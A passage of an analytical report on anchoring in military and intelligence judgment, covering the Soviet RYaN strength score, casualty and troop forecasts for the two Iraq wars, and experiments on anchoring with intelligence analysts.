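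It is less clear that these reports changed the score. The Board says that innocuous items entered "the data base", but it does not trace any of them to a weighted element of the model or to a change in the result. Much of the economic data came from Moscow rather than the residencies. The evidence that the reports added to the leaders' fears is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did so by changing the score.

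### Whether the score moved the leaders

The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it wrote that the extent of the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". A 1988 American intelligence estimate made the narrower claim that the results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

The timing gives some support to the idea that the score influenced Andropov. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says the KGB used the program to prepare an estimate in early 1981, shortly before his speech to the conference. However, a group of technocrats had reportedly also persuaded him that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science. Soviet military intelligence had also warned in October 1980 that a new American nuclear directive was meant to prepare for a sudden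 strike.

Soviet leaders had feared nuclear war before the model existed. History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1972 exercise in which these leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" during the exercise. These projections of a war's damage may well have frightened him, but they did not estimate how likely a war was.

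The model did not calculate the likelihood of war either. According to the 1988 estimate, the KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. Someone who rejected this assumption could accept the score of 45 and conclude only that the Soviet Union was much weaker than its rival. The score alone could not create a fear of attack, though it could make an existing one more precise and urgent.

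Some of the concern may have been justified. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But these simulations tested the survival of nuclear forces, so they cannot show whether 45 was a fair score for Soviet power as a whole.

The way the scare ended counts against the score having had a strong influence. The score had fallen to 45 by 1984, only five points above the critical threshold of 40. Yet urgency inside the KGB had faded by the middle of that year, although some military leaders remained alarmed into the autumn. In November the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks, and by early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of surprise attack seriously. The Board explains that the expected attack had not come, the search had presumably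 found no concrete preparations, and some of the most suspicious leaders had left office. It does not mention the score recovering. If the leaders had followed the score closely, their fear should have lasted as long as the score stayed near 40. This test is incomplete because no scores for 1985 are public.

### The sceptical account

Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons that some historians believe nearly caused a war. Working from archives in the former Soviet bloc, Miles describes RYaN as "little more than a fledgling research and development project" at the time and for many years afterwards. He also quotes Andropov, who privately told the head of East Germany's secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not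 willing to start a war", and that it wanted superiority to defeat the Soviet Union without fighting.

Andropov had given the KGB a much more alarming account a few months earlier. He may have exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder, or played it down to reassure an ally. In the private remark, he accepted that the Americans were seeking superiority but rejected the assumption that they would use it to attack. If he meant this, a low score would have given him little reason to expect a nuclear strike.

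In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) finds Miles convincing and thinks the documents show that officials did not trust RYaN in 1983. He warns against using American archives alone to reconstruct what another government believed.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the Board says the KGB put the model into use in 1979. The program for comparing national strength may have been running while the system for analyzing signs of attack was still in development, but neither account establishes this. If Miles's description applies to both, the figure of 45 came from an experimental system and leaders probably gave it little weight.

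Other researchers maintain that the fear was real. Nate Jones argues from declassified documents that the Kremlin feared an imminent full-scale war. The National Security Archive holds that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid. In 2025 the Archive published new evidence that military leaders feared a preemptive Western strike, and noted that earlier accounts had concentrated on Operation RYAN and Gordievsky. The new evidence strengthens the case for a war scare, but it also makes the model less necessary to explain it.

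All these accounts rest on limited testimony. Gordievsky could describe the London residency firsthand, but he did not attend Politburo meetings. American analysts received their most important information about the model only in the spring of 1987, from a source whose identity is still secret. Critics quoted by the National Security Archive complain that writers on the scare keep citing one another and relying on "the same scanty evidence".

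American analysts' own views also shifted. In May 1984 they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they repeated this almost word for word in August. The 1988 estimate accepted that high-level fear lay behind Operation RYAN, but another estimate later that year returned to the earlier doubts. The Advisory Board quoted an internal review that blamed past intelligence failures partly on "perseveration", a reluctance to revise early judgments in light of new evidence. This resembles anchoring, although the analysts held on to a conclusion rather than a number.

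On the available evidence, the score more likely reflected and reinforced Soviet leaders' existing fears than caused them. As in the 1945 case, researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice because they have no earlier estimate.

### What a threshold adds

A leader who read only that Soviet power stood at 45 would still have to decide whether that was dangerous. With a threshold of 40, he no longer had to make that judgment, but the threshold could be wrong even if the score was right. The Board does not explain how the program's experts chose the threshold. It rested on the assumption that weakness invites attack, so a leader who doubted that assumption had reason to ignore the threshold even if he trusted the score.

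A threshold can also turn small errors into alarms. Suppose that the true score stayed at 45 all year and that the model's typical error was five points. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the monthly reports would show a score below 40. If each month's error was independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.841¹² ≈ 0.87

This calculation is illustrative, because no source gives the model's real error. A badly chosen weight would affect every report equally, which would make the yearly chance lower than 87%. But even a 16% chance is high if the alarm might lead to war. A five-point error would also be enough for anyone who wanted to slant the model.

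The threshold might also have acted as an anchor. Checking whether each monthly score was above or below a known danger threshold is the same kind of comparison as in the wheel experiment, and it could pull a leader's own estimate of Soviet strength toward 40. This is only an inference from laboratory experiments.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when someone crosses it. The Advisory Board recommended that American analysts judge both how likely each explanation of an adversary's behavior is and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A similar rule applies to alarms. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of failing to act before a real attack, action is worthwhile when the probability of attack exceeds

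F / (F + M)

Warning the Politburo by mistake would do little harm, so even a small probability of attack could justify a warning. A preemptive strike would require a far higher probability, because striking on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Yet the censored passages tie both the warning and the strike to the same threshold of 40, on a score that did not measure probability.

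## Casualty, duration and troop estimates for the two Iraq wars

Outsiders cannot check the KGB's score, because its formula is still secret and no war ever tested it. American casualty forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War are much easier to judge, because analysts published several before the fighting, journalists and historians revealed some of the military's own, and both could soon be compared with the actual casualties.

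Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United States first sent about 230,000 troops to defend Saudi Arabia, and in November President George H. W. Bush announced that he would nearly double the force so that it could attack. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991 and invaded on 24 February. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) puts American combat losses at 148 killed and 467 wounded, or 615 in all.

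### The forecasts of 1990 and 1991

Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and military historian whose firm later became The Dupuy Institute, made the most detailed public forecast. His computer model compared the size of two armies, adjusted the comparison for human factors such as leadership and morale, and took its loss rates from past battles. According to Dupuy (1991), in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*, he rated American forces as twice as effective as Iraqi forces of the same size, and expected air power to triple that advantage. He assumed 435,000 coalition troops and 480,000 Iraqis, so the coalition's advantage came to

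(435,000 / 480,000) × 2 × 3 ≈ 5.4

Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a simulation, the Adaptive Dynamic Model, in which each army changes its behavior as its losses mount. The political scientist Barry Posen worked from the loss rates of the Allies in Normandy and of Israel in 1967 and 1973. John Mearsheimer, also a political scientist, judged without a model that the Iraqi army was far worse than its opponents.

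The table combines their forecasts with two military figures. Most entries come from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), and Dupuy's scenarios come from the institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016).

| Forecast | Expected ground war | American casualties | Killed | Killed, as a multiple of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy, frontal attack | 10–20 days | 10,190–11,290 | 1,858–2,068 | 13–14 |
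| Dupuy, triple envelopment | 10–20 days | 6,853–8,053 | 1,319–1,529 | 9–10 |
| Epstein | 15–21 days | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 | 7–28 |
| Posen | about 20 days | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case | 7 |
| Mearsheimer | a week or less | no figure | under 1,000 | under 7 |
| Central Command medical staff, December | no figure | 20,000 | 7,000 | 47 |
| Army Personnel Command, February | first five days only | 20,000 | no figure | – |

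Central Command, under General Norman Schwarzkopf, ran the war. The December figure comes from a journalist's account of a briefing to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so it is less reliable than the published forecasts.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) found that every published forecast was too high, most by more than a factor of ten. The models did predict the winner correctly. In December 1990, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that computer models of ground warfare supported the administration's promise of an overwhelming victory.

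After the war, Dupuy claimed that nobody else had come as close as he had. Mearsheimer's ceiling of 1,000 killed was lower than Dupuy's figures for a frontal attack or a triple envelopment, though a ceiling is easier to get right than an estimate. It is also unclear which of Dupuy's numbers to compare with the outcome. His own review gives 5,759 casualties for his preferred scenario. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, an Army officer's monograph (Anderson, 2020), gives 3,337 as the forecast in Dupuy's book. A congressional summary of his testimony gives 9,000 for an envelopment. These figures were too high by factors of about 9, 5 and 15 respectively. Dupuy allowed for an error of 50% either way, but the outcome was below that range for every scenario with a ground attack.

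### Why they were too high

Army planners could look up expected losses in a field manual, which Anderson reproduces. An officer chose the type of operation, read off a daily percentage and multiplied it by the number of troops. For a division attacking a fortified zone, the battle loss was 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. Over five days, ignoring the shrinking of the division as it lost men, this comes to

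6.3% + 4 × 3.2% = 19.1%

At the table's rate of 19.1%, seven divisions of 15,000 would lose about 20,000 soldiers. This matches the Personnel Command's February forecast, but no source shows that its staff made this calculation. The manual drew mainly on the First World War and the Korean War. The table took no account of the enemy, so the rate would have been the same against an Iraqi conscript division as against a Soviet guards division.

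The Personnel Command forecast about 4,000 casualties a day over five days. The ground war lasted just over four days, and Anderson counts 519 casualties in it, or about 125 a day. The forecast and the war were similar in length, so the error cannot have come from expecting a long war.

Duration looks more important in Dupuy's case, but Anderson's adjustment for it is too generous to the model. Anderson scales the forecast of 3,337 down from a campaign of 30 to 42 days to one of five days, gets 540 and concludes that the model was within 4% of the truth. The scaling uses a duration that nobody knew beforehand, and it spreads the losses evenly over a campaign that included weeks of bombing, when few American ground troops would have been fighting. Duration also mattered much less in Dupuy's own table. Extending the ground attack from 10 days to 20 raised the total for a triple envelopment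 from 6,853 to only 8,053, because most of the predicted casualties came from hard fighting at the start.

There were also far fewer Iraqi troops than anyone had assumed. A postwar Air Force survey put the Iraqi army in and near Kuwait at 336,000 in January 1991, with units short of men and many soldiers on leave. Desertion and bombing had reduced it to perhaps 200,000 to 220,000 by the time the coalition invaded. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992) reports a congressional finding that the number may have been as low as 183,000. If casualties rise in proportion to the number of defenders, Dupuy's assumption of 480,000 troops made his forecast about 2.3 times too high. Correcting for that removes a good part of his error, but his preferred forecast would still be about four times the actual outcome.

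The largest part of the overestimate seems to have come from expecting Iraqi forces to resist more intensely than they did. Dupuy reached much the same conclusion in March 1991, when he blamed the error on underestimating the bombing, Iraqi surprise and the coalition's superiority in combat. His corrected estimate for a four-day war was 496 casualties, but he did not publish the details, and The Dupuy Institute says nobody can now assess the recalculation.

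Historians disagree about whether the Iraqis chose not to fight or fought badly. John Mueller argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that Iraqi resistance was mostly token. Biddle accepts this for the conscripts at the border but not for the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. He estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. At the battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles and lost one crew member to Iraqi fire. Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes let new American weapons perform as well as they did on the test range. He thinks coalition losses might have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts against a more skilful army.

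If Biddle is right, the forecasters made a defensible assumption that turned out to be false. The coalition lost 240 killed out of 795,000 troops. Even a forecaster who used Israel's 1967 victory as the reference campaign in 1990 would have overestimated the coalition's death rate more than tenfold. By comparison, the choice between Luzon and Okinawa as the reference campaign in 1945 changed the projection for Kyushu by a factor of 2.5.

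### What the forecasts changed

The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by one Army corps and a Marine force. The Dupuy Institute says that concern about casualties was one reason the administration approved Schwarzkopf's alternative, a flanking attack by two Army corps and more Marines. The estimates thus helped to change the plan they were based on, so nobody can fairly compare them with the war that followed. The change of plan seems to explain only a little of the gap between estimated and actual casualties, since the triple envelopment in Dupuy's model produced about 30% fewer casualties than the frontal attack.

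The medical staff prepared for the high figure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties--Schwarzkopf* (1991) reports that the forces had 18,000 hospital beds in 65 facilities, with a staff of 41,000. The Army Reserve called up all or part of each of its 24 augmentation hospitals. Anderson counts this as a consequence of overestimation, along with $323 million in canceled Army and Navy contracts, though some, such as the Navy's fuel contracts, had more to do with the length of the war than with casualties.

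Preparing so many beds was not necessarily a mistake. Schwarzkopf told the Senate that 20,000 was a worst case, and a hospital planner should aim higher than the expected number of wounded. If a missing bed does 19 times as much harm as an unused one, the planner should keep adding beds until the chance of needing another falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A figure chosen this way should prove too high in 19 wars out of 20. MacArthur drew the same distinction in 1945 when he called his 105,050 a cautious planning figure. The danger is that others will read such figures as forecasts.

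In September 1990 U.S. News & World Report attributed an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded to the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council, and the press traced it to Defense Department computer models. Dupuy later quoted the columnist Jack Anderson as having reported 20,000 to 30,000 killed in two weeks, which turned a range for dead and wounded into one for deaths alone. Officials kept their own figures secret during the war because they feared losing public support.

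On 8 January 1991, Les Aspin, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, described three possible outcomes to his colleagues in *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991). In the first, air power would win almost alone. In the second, a ground attack would succeed in less than a month, with 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. In the third, the fighting would last several months and cause 10,000 to 20,000 casualties. Witnesses had supported Dupuy's estimates partly because his forecast for the 1989 invasion of Panama was accurate, although one short war against a small army was limited evidence. Congress authorized the use of force on 12 January, by only 52 votes to 47 in the Senate. The forecasts may have contributed to the narrow margin, but members also disagreed about whether sanctions needed more time.

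The models may have slowed the attack. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that some American units advanced too cautiously because the enemies in their models and training simulations had fought to the death.

### Whether 20,000 was an anchor

The number 20,000 was the bottom of the range reported in September, the medical staff's estimate in December and the Personnel Command's forecast in February. In the meantime, the coalition had changed its plan, nearly doubled its force and bombed the Iraqi army for a month. Anchoring on the first number would produce this kind of repetition despite such changes.

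But the three figures measured different things. The first apparently covered a whole war fought under the old plan, while the last covered only five days under the new one. If the staff used the field manual's percentages, doubling the force would have doubled the projected losses, and a month of bombing would not have reduced them, because the manual's table did not take the enemy into account. The same total could therefore recur without anchoring. Aspin's worst case is more suggestive. He gave a range of 10,000 to 20,000 casualties just after quoting a newspaper's report that unnamed Pentagon sources expected that many. The report may have anchored him, or he may have deferred to the Pentagon's judgment.

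Schwarzkopf is this case's closest example of a commander using a decision-support system. Central Command had built a computer model for an exercise held days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Anderson, citing the Washington Post, reports that Schwarzkopf ran hundreds of war games between August and January. One run projected 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded, and another projected 30,000 casualties in the first twenty days. Schwarzkopf reportedly expected 5,000 to 10,000. He seems to have discounted the worst runs heavily, but nobody recorded his estimate before he saw them, so his weight of advice is unknown.

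Schwarzkopf had good reason to discount the model's numbers. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), two RAND analysts, had warned in a draft of March 1990 that the Defense Department's approach to building and using combat models was "fatally flawed". Dupuy had also said before the war that the department's models predicted losses that were far too high by historical standards. Yet Schwarzkopf's own range was still 8 to 16 times the actual total. Either the model's numbers still influenced him, or he believed the Iraqi army was as strong as the model assumed. Many planners thought it was strong because Iraq had just spent most of a decade fighting Iran.

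### The shrinking invasion force of 2003

By late 2001 the administration of George W. Bush was considering another war with Iraq, this time to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Central Command's existing plan, OPLAN 1003-98, called for as many as 500,000 troops, a force on the scale of 1991. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, later recalled that when he briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on the plan, Rumsfeld said he saw no need for more than 125,000 troops.

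General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, spent the next year producing smaller and faster plans. Under the first versions the whole force would assemble before attacking, but under later ones the attack would begin while units were still arriving. In October 2002 the Brookings Institution analyst Michael O'Hanlon assumed an invasion force of about 250,000 in his congressional testimony, *War Against Saddam's Regime*, in line with Pentagon plans leaked that summer. In March 2003 roughly 150,000 ground troops, including a British division, invaded from Kuwait. Politics outside the Pentagon caused part of the final reduction, because Turkey had refused to let an American division attack from the north.

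If Rumsfeld's 125,000 had been ordinary advice to a planner who started at 500,000, the weight of advice would have been

(500,000 − 150,000) / (500,000 − 125,000) ≈ 0.93

This comparison exaggerates the movement because the larger figure covered more than ground troops. Counting air and naval personnel, the United States had about 250,000 people in the region, which gives a weight of about 0.67. It had also been unclear whom to count in Leahy's multiplication for Kyushu.

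On either count, the inherited plan was a weak anchor. Planners who adjust too little stop close to their starting point, but these planners ended much nearer to Rumsfeld's number. Rumsfeld was Franks's superior, however, and a general can cut a plan because the secretary wants a smaller one without necessarily changing his estimate of what the war requires. The revisions look more like bargaining between unequal parties. Rumsfeld's number may have acted as an anchor in those negotiations, as a low opening offer does in a sale, but the troop totals don't show how much of its effect was psychological and how much came from his authority.

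Supporters of a smaller force often cited Afghanistan, where in late 2001 a few special forces, American air power and local fighters had overthrown the Taliban. The revisions moved toward a force that small but stopped well short of it. O'Hanlon explained that the comparison was poor because the Afghan opposition had been half as large as the Taliban and at least as well armed, whereas Saddam's army was five times the size of the entire Iraqi opposition and could shelter in cities. He thought relying on even 50,000 to 75,000 American troops would be risky.

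Planners who remembered the size of the 1991 coalition had a reason to want half a million troops for the second war, while those who remembered how quickly the Iraqis collapsed had a reason to think far fewer would be enough. Because the 1991 victory can explain either a high or a low estimate, nobody can test whether it was the anchor.

The forecasting failures of 1990 made O'Hanlon more cautious about casualties. He reminded Congress of those failures and offered a range of 100 to 5,000 American dead, based on more recent urban battles. Scaling up the American losses in Panama to the size of the Iraqi army gave about 2,000 deaths, or about 500 if only the elite units fought. Scaling up the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which 18 Americans died on a raid by 160, gave 1,000 or more deaths in the first assault on Baghdad alone. About 140 Americans had died when President Bush declared the end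 of major combat on 1 May 2003. The total passed 4,000 during the occupation.

### Troops for the occupation

On 25 February 2003 a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki deferred to the commanders in the region on the exact number but suggested "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told the House Budget Committee that this figure was "wildly off the mark". He said it was hard to imagine that keeping order after the war would take more troops than winning it.

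Wolfowitz was using the size of the invasion force as a ceiling for the occupation. The two depend on different things. An invader needs enough strength to defeat an army, which may collapse in weeks, but an occupier needs enough people to police a population, which stays the same size however quickly the army falls. James Quinlivan, a RAND mathematician, had compared past stability operations on this basis in 1995. In difficult cases such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, the security forces numbered about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq, with about 25 million people, the ratio gives

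25,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 500,000

The roughly 150,000 troops of the invasion came to 6 per 1,000 Iraqis. Quinlivan's ratio includes local police and soldiers, so meeting it did not require half a million Americans, but the occupiers had to keep Iraq's own forces working or replace them. In May 2003 the occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army.

Other precedents gave lower totals. O'Hanlon cited work by the Army's Center of Military History that suggested 100,000 occupying troops. He thought this was too low, because NATO had begun with 50,000 in Bosnia, a country less than one-fifth the size of Iraq, and scaling that up gave more than 200,000. He assumed that Americans would supply 15% to 25% of the force, which put the American contribution in the first year at between 15,000 and 60,000. Shinseki's answer lay within the range of these precedents, so anchoring is not needed to explain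 it. However, it was also close to the troop numbers in the old war plan, which he would have known.

The administration's predictions about the war's length were also right about the invasion and wrong about what came after it. Rumsfeld said in February that the war "could last six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." Vice President Cheney expected weeks rather than months. Baghdad fell in three weeks. Central Command's planning slides from the summer of 2002 projected that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006, but about 140,000 were there that month.

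## Anchoring experiments with intelligence analysts and officers

Experiments can measure how strongly a figure influences the people who see it, which the historical cases cannot show for the leaders involved. Researchers in several countries have run such experiments with officers and intelligence analysts.

### Swedish officers and the last threat assessment

Analysts in Swedish military intelligence normally start a threat assessment by reading the previous one. They then add new information and decide whether the threat has changed. Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, linked this practice to anchoring. Swedish Defense University's *The intelligence services' assessments are influenced by the organizational culture* describes their experiment, which concerned the threat to Swedish units in Afghanistan. One group assessed the threat without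 any earlier assessment. A second group received some material from earlier assessments, and a third received more.

The group that worked alone ended up furthest from the earlier assessments, while the other two stayed close to them. Officers who had seen the earlier material were also reluctant to lower the threat level, and most recommended raising it.

The earlier assessments clearly influenced the officers, but those assessments may have contained good information about the area. A threat level also has no known true value to compare with the officers' answers. The Swedish Defense University's account gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so it does not provide enough information to calculate an anchoring index.

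Anchoring does not fully explain the officers' reluctance to lower the level, because an anchor should discourage changes in either direction. Bang suggests that the officers preferred to be cautious. Wrongly lowering the level may get soldiers killed, whereas wrongly raising it mostly wastes their time and restricts their movement. Such caution may be sensible in a single recommendation, but under the Swedish rule the next analyst starts from the raised level and may add another safety margin.

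*Military intelligence analysis*, Bang's (2017) doctoral dissertation, traces bias in assessments to an institution's working rules and shared beliefs. If he is right, training individual analysts will achieve little while those rules still put the old assessment in front of them. Bang, an intelligence officer who has served in Afghanistan, wants analysts to be more open about how they reach their conclusions. He does not ask them to start from scratch each time, which he considers nearly impossible with so much information coming in.

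### Israeli analysts given someone else's number

Yoffe and Matania (2011), in *Anchoring Effect as a Fundamental Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, ran six experiments that used numbers or units of time as anchors. Participants imagined they were intelligence analysts, read about ten short invented reports and answered questions about them. The scenarios involved places the Israeli participants did not know well, such as the border between North and South Korea. In each experiment, the two groups read the same reports and differed only in the anchor. The index in the last column is calculated from the medians.

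| Participants | Question | Low and high anchors | Median answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 students | North Korean soldiers on the border | "More or less than" 20,000 or 200,000 | 22,500 and 100,000 | 0.43 |
| 31 students | Time until a terrorist cell is ready | "How many days" or "how many weeks" | 2 and 7 days | – |
| 47 intelligence cadets | Time until a terrorist cell is ready | "How many days" or "how many weeks" | 2 and 10.5 days | – |
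| 37 analysts | Months until Georgian missiles are operational | Colleagues' estimate of 3 or 18 | 3 and 15 | 0.80 |
| 52 intelligence cadets | Months until Georgian missiles are operational | Colleagues' range of 1–6 or 12–18 | 3 and 12 | 0.78 (using midpoints) |
| 33 analysts | North Korean soldiers on the border | Discredited agent's 20,000 or 200,000 | 15,000 and 125,000 | 0.61 |

All the indices are higher than the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. The highest comes from the analysts who estimated when the Georgian army's new anti-tank missiles would be ready. They played Russian intelligence analysts whose chief wanted them to check another group's estimate, and the instructions stated that this group had seen exactly the same reports. The calculation is

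(15 − 3) / (18 − 3) = 0.8

The questionnaire's design probably inflated this figure. Analysts had to give their own estimate only if they thought the group's was wrong, so anyone who thought three months was roughly right was presumably counted as answering exactly three.

Heavy reliance on the group may also have been reasonable. Suppose that the group had four members, each as good as the analyst checking their work, who judged separately and averaged their answers. Any error that everyone makes because the reports are misleading affects the average and the analyst equally, so it does not change the best weight. The members' remaining errors partly cancel, which leaves the average with a quarter of the analyst's own error variance. The warranted weight is then

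1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8

Yoffe and Matania had invented the group and chosen the numbers themselves. Like the commander whose contractor misstated the software's accuracy, the analysts may have reasoned well from false information. But their chief could not treat an answer as a second opinion if it was mostly the number attributed to the group.

The experiment with the discredited agent is stronger evidence of error. The agent reported that North Korea's leader had ordered an increase to either 20,000 or 200,000 soldiers along the border. The analysts then learned that a polygraph test had found him unreliable and that he had lied to his handlers before, and they were told to treat all his reports with great caution. The anchoring index was still 0.61. Giving his number that much weight would be warranted only if the analysts' own typical error were about 25% larger than his. That is conceivable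 for people who knew almost nothing about the Korean border, but they had little reason to think that an agent known to have lied was more accurate than they were.

The group that saw 200,000 was split, which its median does not show. About a quarter of its members answered 10,000 or less, and about a quarter answered 200,000 or more. Some seem to have dismissed the report and others to have adopted it, much as participants did with the population figures in Schweickart's experiments.

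The experiment about the terrorist cell had no numerical anchor. Participants read about Tamil Tiger militants in Sri Lanka who planned to attack with an aircraft full of explosives, and estimated "within how many days" or "within how many weeks" they would be ready. Rounding probably explains part of the difference between the answers in days and in weeks, because someone who expected three days would have to round up to one week. People can also infer from the wording what answer the person asking expects. Yoffe and Matania recommend asking "how long", which takes no extra effort and removes both problems.

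None of the six experiments had a group without an anchor, so they cannot show whether the low or the high number shifted estimates more. The samples of analysts were also small, but all six found a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction.

### Anchors and early evidence

Researchers also use the word "anchoring" when people give too much weight to the first evidence they receive, even if it contains no number. This is an order effect, and it can work against a numerical anchor. Suppose the briefing on the river crossing has seven slides and the projection of 1,000 casualties is on the last. If early evidence counts most, that slide should have the least influence. But if the projection acts as an anchor, it could have a strong influence, because the commander makes her estimate right after seeing it. Rearranging the slides might reduce an order effect but would not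 remove the anchor.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) studied how tactical intelligence analysts from the US Army treat early evidence. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment. Working in pairs, the analysts saw an initial picture of a battlefield, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

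Pairs were generally confident in whichever route they had chosen, and their confidence tended to rise. The analysts usually recognized when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than a supporting report. They often treated contradictory reports as neutral and sometimes as enemy deception.

It was reasonable to keep the original choice, because the new evidence was balanced. Suppose a pair began with 60% confidence in one route, 30% in another and 10% in the third. If the reports were equally strong, the odds between the two leading routes should have stayed at 2 to 1. Confidence in the favorite could still rise a little, because reports that supported either leading route counted against the third, but it should never have exceeded 67%. The unequal weighting of the reports is therefore better evidence of bias than the rise in confidence.

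Cheikes and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants judged what had caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, dividing 100 points among three explanations. Early evidence favored two of them, a crewman ramming powder bags in too hard and sabotage by the gun captain. Later evidence weakened both, and the researchers judged that it left the third explanation, friction, with the best support. Among participants who used no special method, the ramming explanation still rose from 38 to 43 points, while friction fell from 30 to about 29.

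Cheikes and colleagues consider this weak evidence of anchoring, because participants varied widely and did not always share the researchers' view of the evidence. They are more confident about how participants weighted evidence. The more strongly participants believed an explanation, the more support for it they saw in the next round of evidence (combined correlation 0.31). The correlation was 0.23 among those with intelligence experience and 0.47 among the rest, so experience may have given some protection. Participants and researchers seldom disagreed about which way a piece of evidence pointed.

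Early evidence does not always influence judgments most. Cheikes and colleagues note that in much of the research on order effects, the latest evidence had the most influence, usually in tasks with only a few items. Other studies have found either pattern, depending on whether people could explain away the later evidence.

In war, old information may deserve less weight because the enemy has moved. Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) simulated this problem in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* by giving participants seven cues about an enemy threat, one after another. Participants gave the early cues too much weight. In a second experiment, instructions emphasizing the age of the information led participants to weight the latest cues more appropriately, but some anchoring remained.

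How much weight an analyst should give an early cue depends on how fast the situation changes. If cues lost 20% of their value each time a new one arrived, the first of seven should get about 7% of the total weight and the last about 25%. If nothing had changed, each should get about 14%. Weighting all seven equally could therefore be right for a fixed minefield but give too much weight to early cues about a moving tank column.

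Official guidance often does not separate the two effects. The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service's *Cognitive Biases* (2024), a handbook for analysts, defines anchoring as the influence of information that arrives early in a decision. Its examples include an analyst who relies on her predecessor's work and a kidnapper who opens with a demand for 8 million francs. The demand is a numerical anchor, but the predecessor's work might contain no numbers.

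The two effects may still be connected, because an anchor could change which evidence seems important. Yoffe and Matania asked participants in the terrorist-cell experiments which reports had mattered most. One report described a delivery due the next day, which suggested that an attack was close. Students asked about days gave this report 12 of their 15 choices, while those asked about weeks gave it 6 of 16. The difference among cadets was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants chose the reports after giving their estimates, so they may have been justifying those estimates.

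### Whether training and analytic methods help

Knowing about anchoring does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The 31 students in the terrorist-cell experiment had learned about the effect in an earlier course, but the wording of the question still moved their median from 2 days to 7. The cadets' median moved further, from 2 to 10.5, but the cadets differed from the students in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the course helped.

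The Sirius program of IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded video games that used practice as well as explanation to teach players to recognize anchoring and other biases. A good test of this training would give trained analysts a case like the Georgian missiles some weeks later, without telling them that it concerned anchoring. This would be more convincing than higher scores on puzzles like those in the games, which would not prove that players make better assessments at work.

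Intelligence agencies have put more faith in structured methods, especially Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations as columns and evidence as rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the USS Iowa experiment, the method did not significantly reduce participants' attachment to the first explanation. It led participants without intelligence experience to weigh evidence more evenly, but made no difference for the experienced analysts.

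*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested whether the method made probability judgments more accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to learn and use it or to work as they liked. The analysts read about an invented region in which four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these a captured man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

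Analysts who used the method missed these answers by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Random answers would have missed by 33 points. The method helped analysts recognize which characteristics were most informative, but it didn't improve their probabilities. One likely reason is that the method counts only evidence against an explanation. It also has no step for considering how common each tribe was to begin with.

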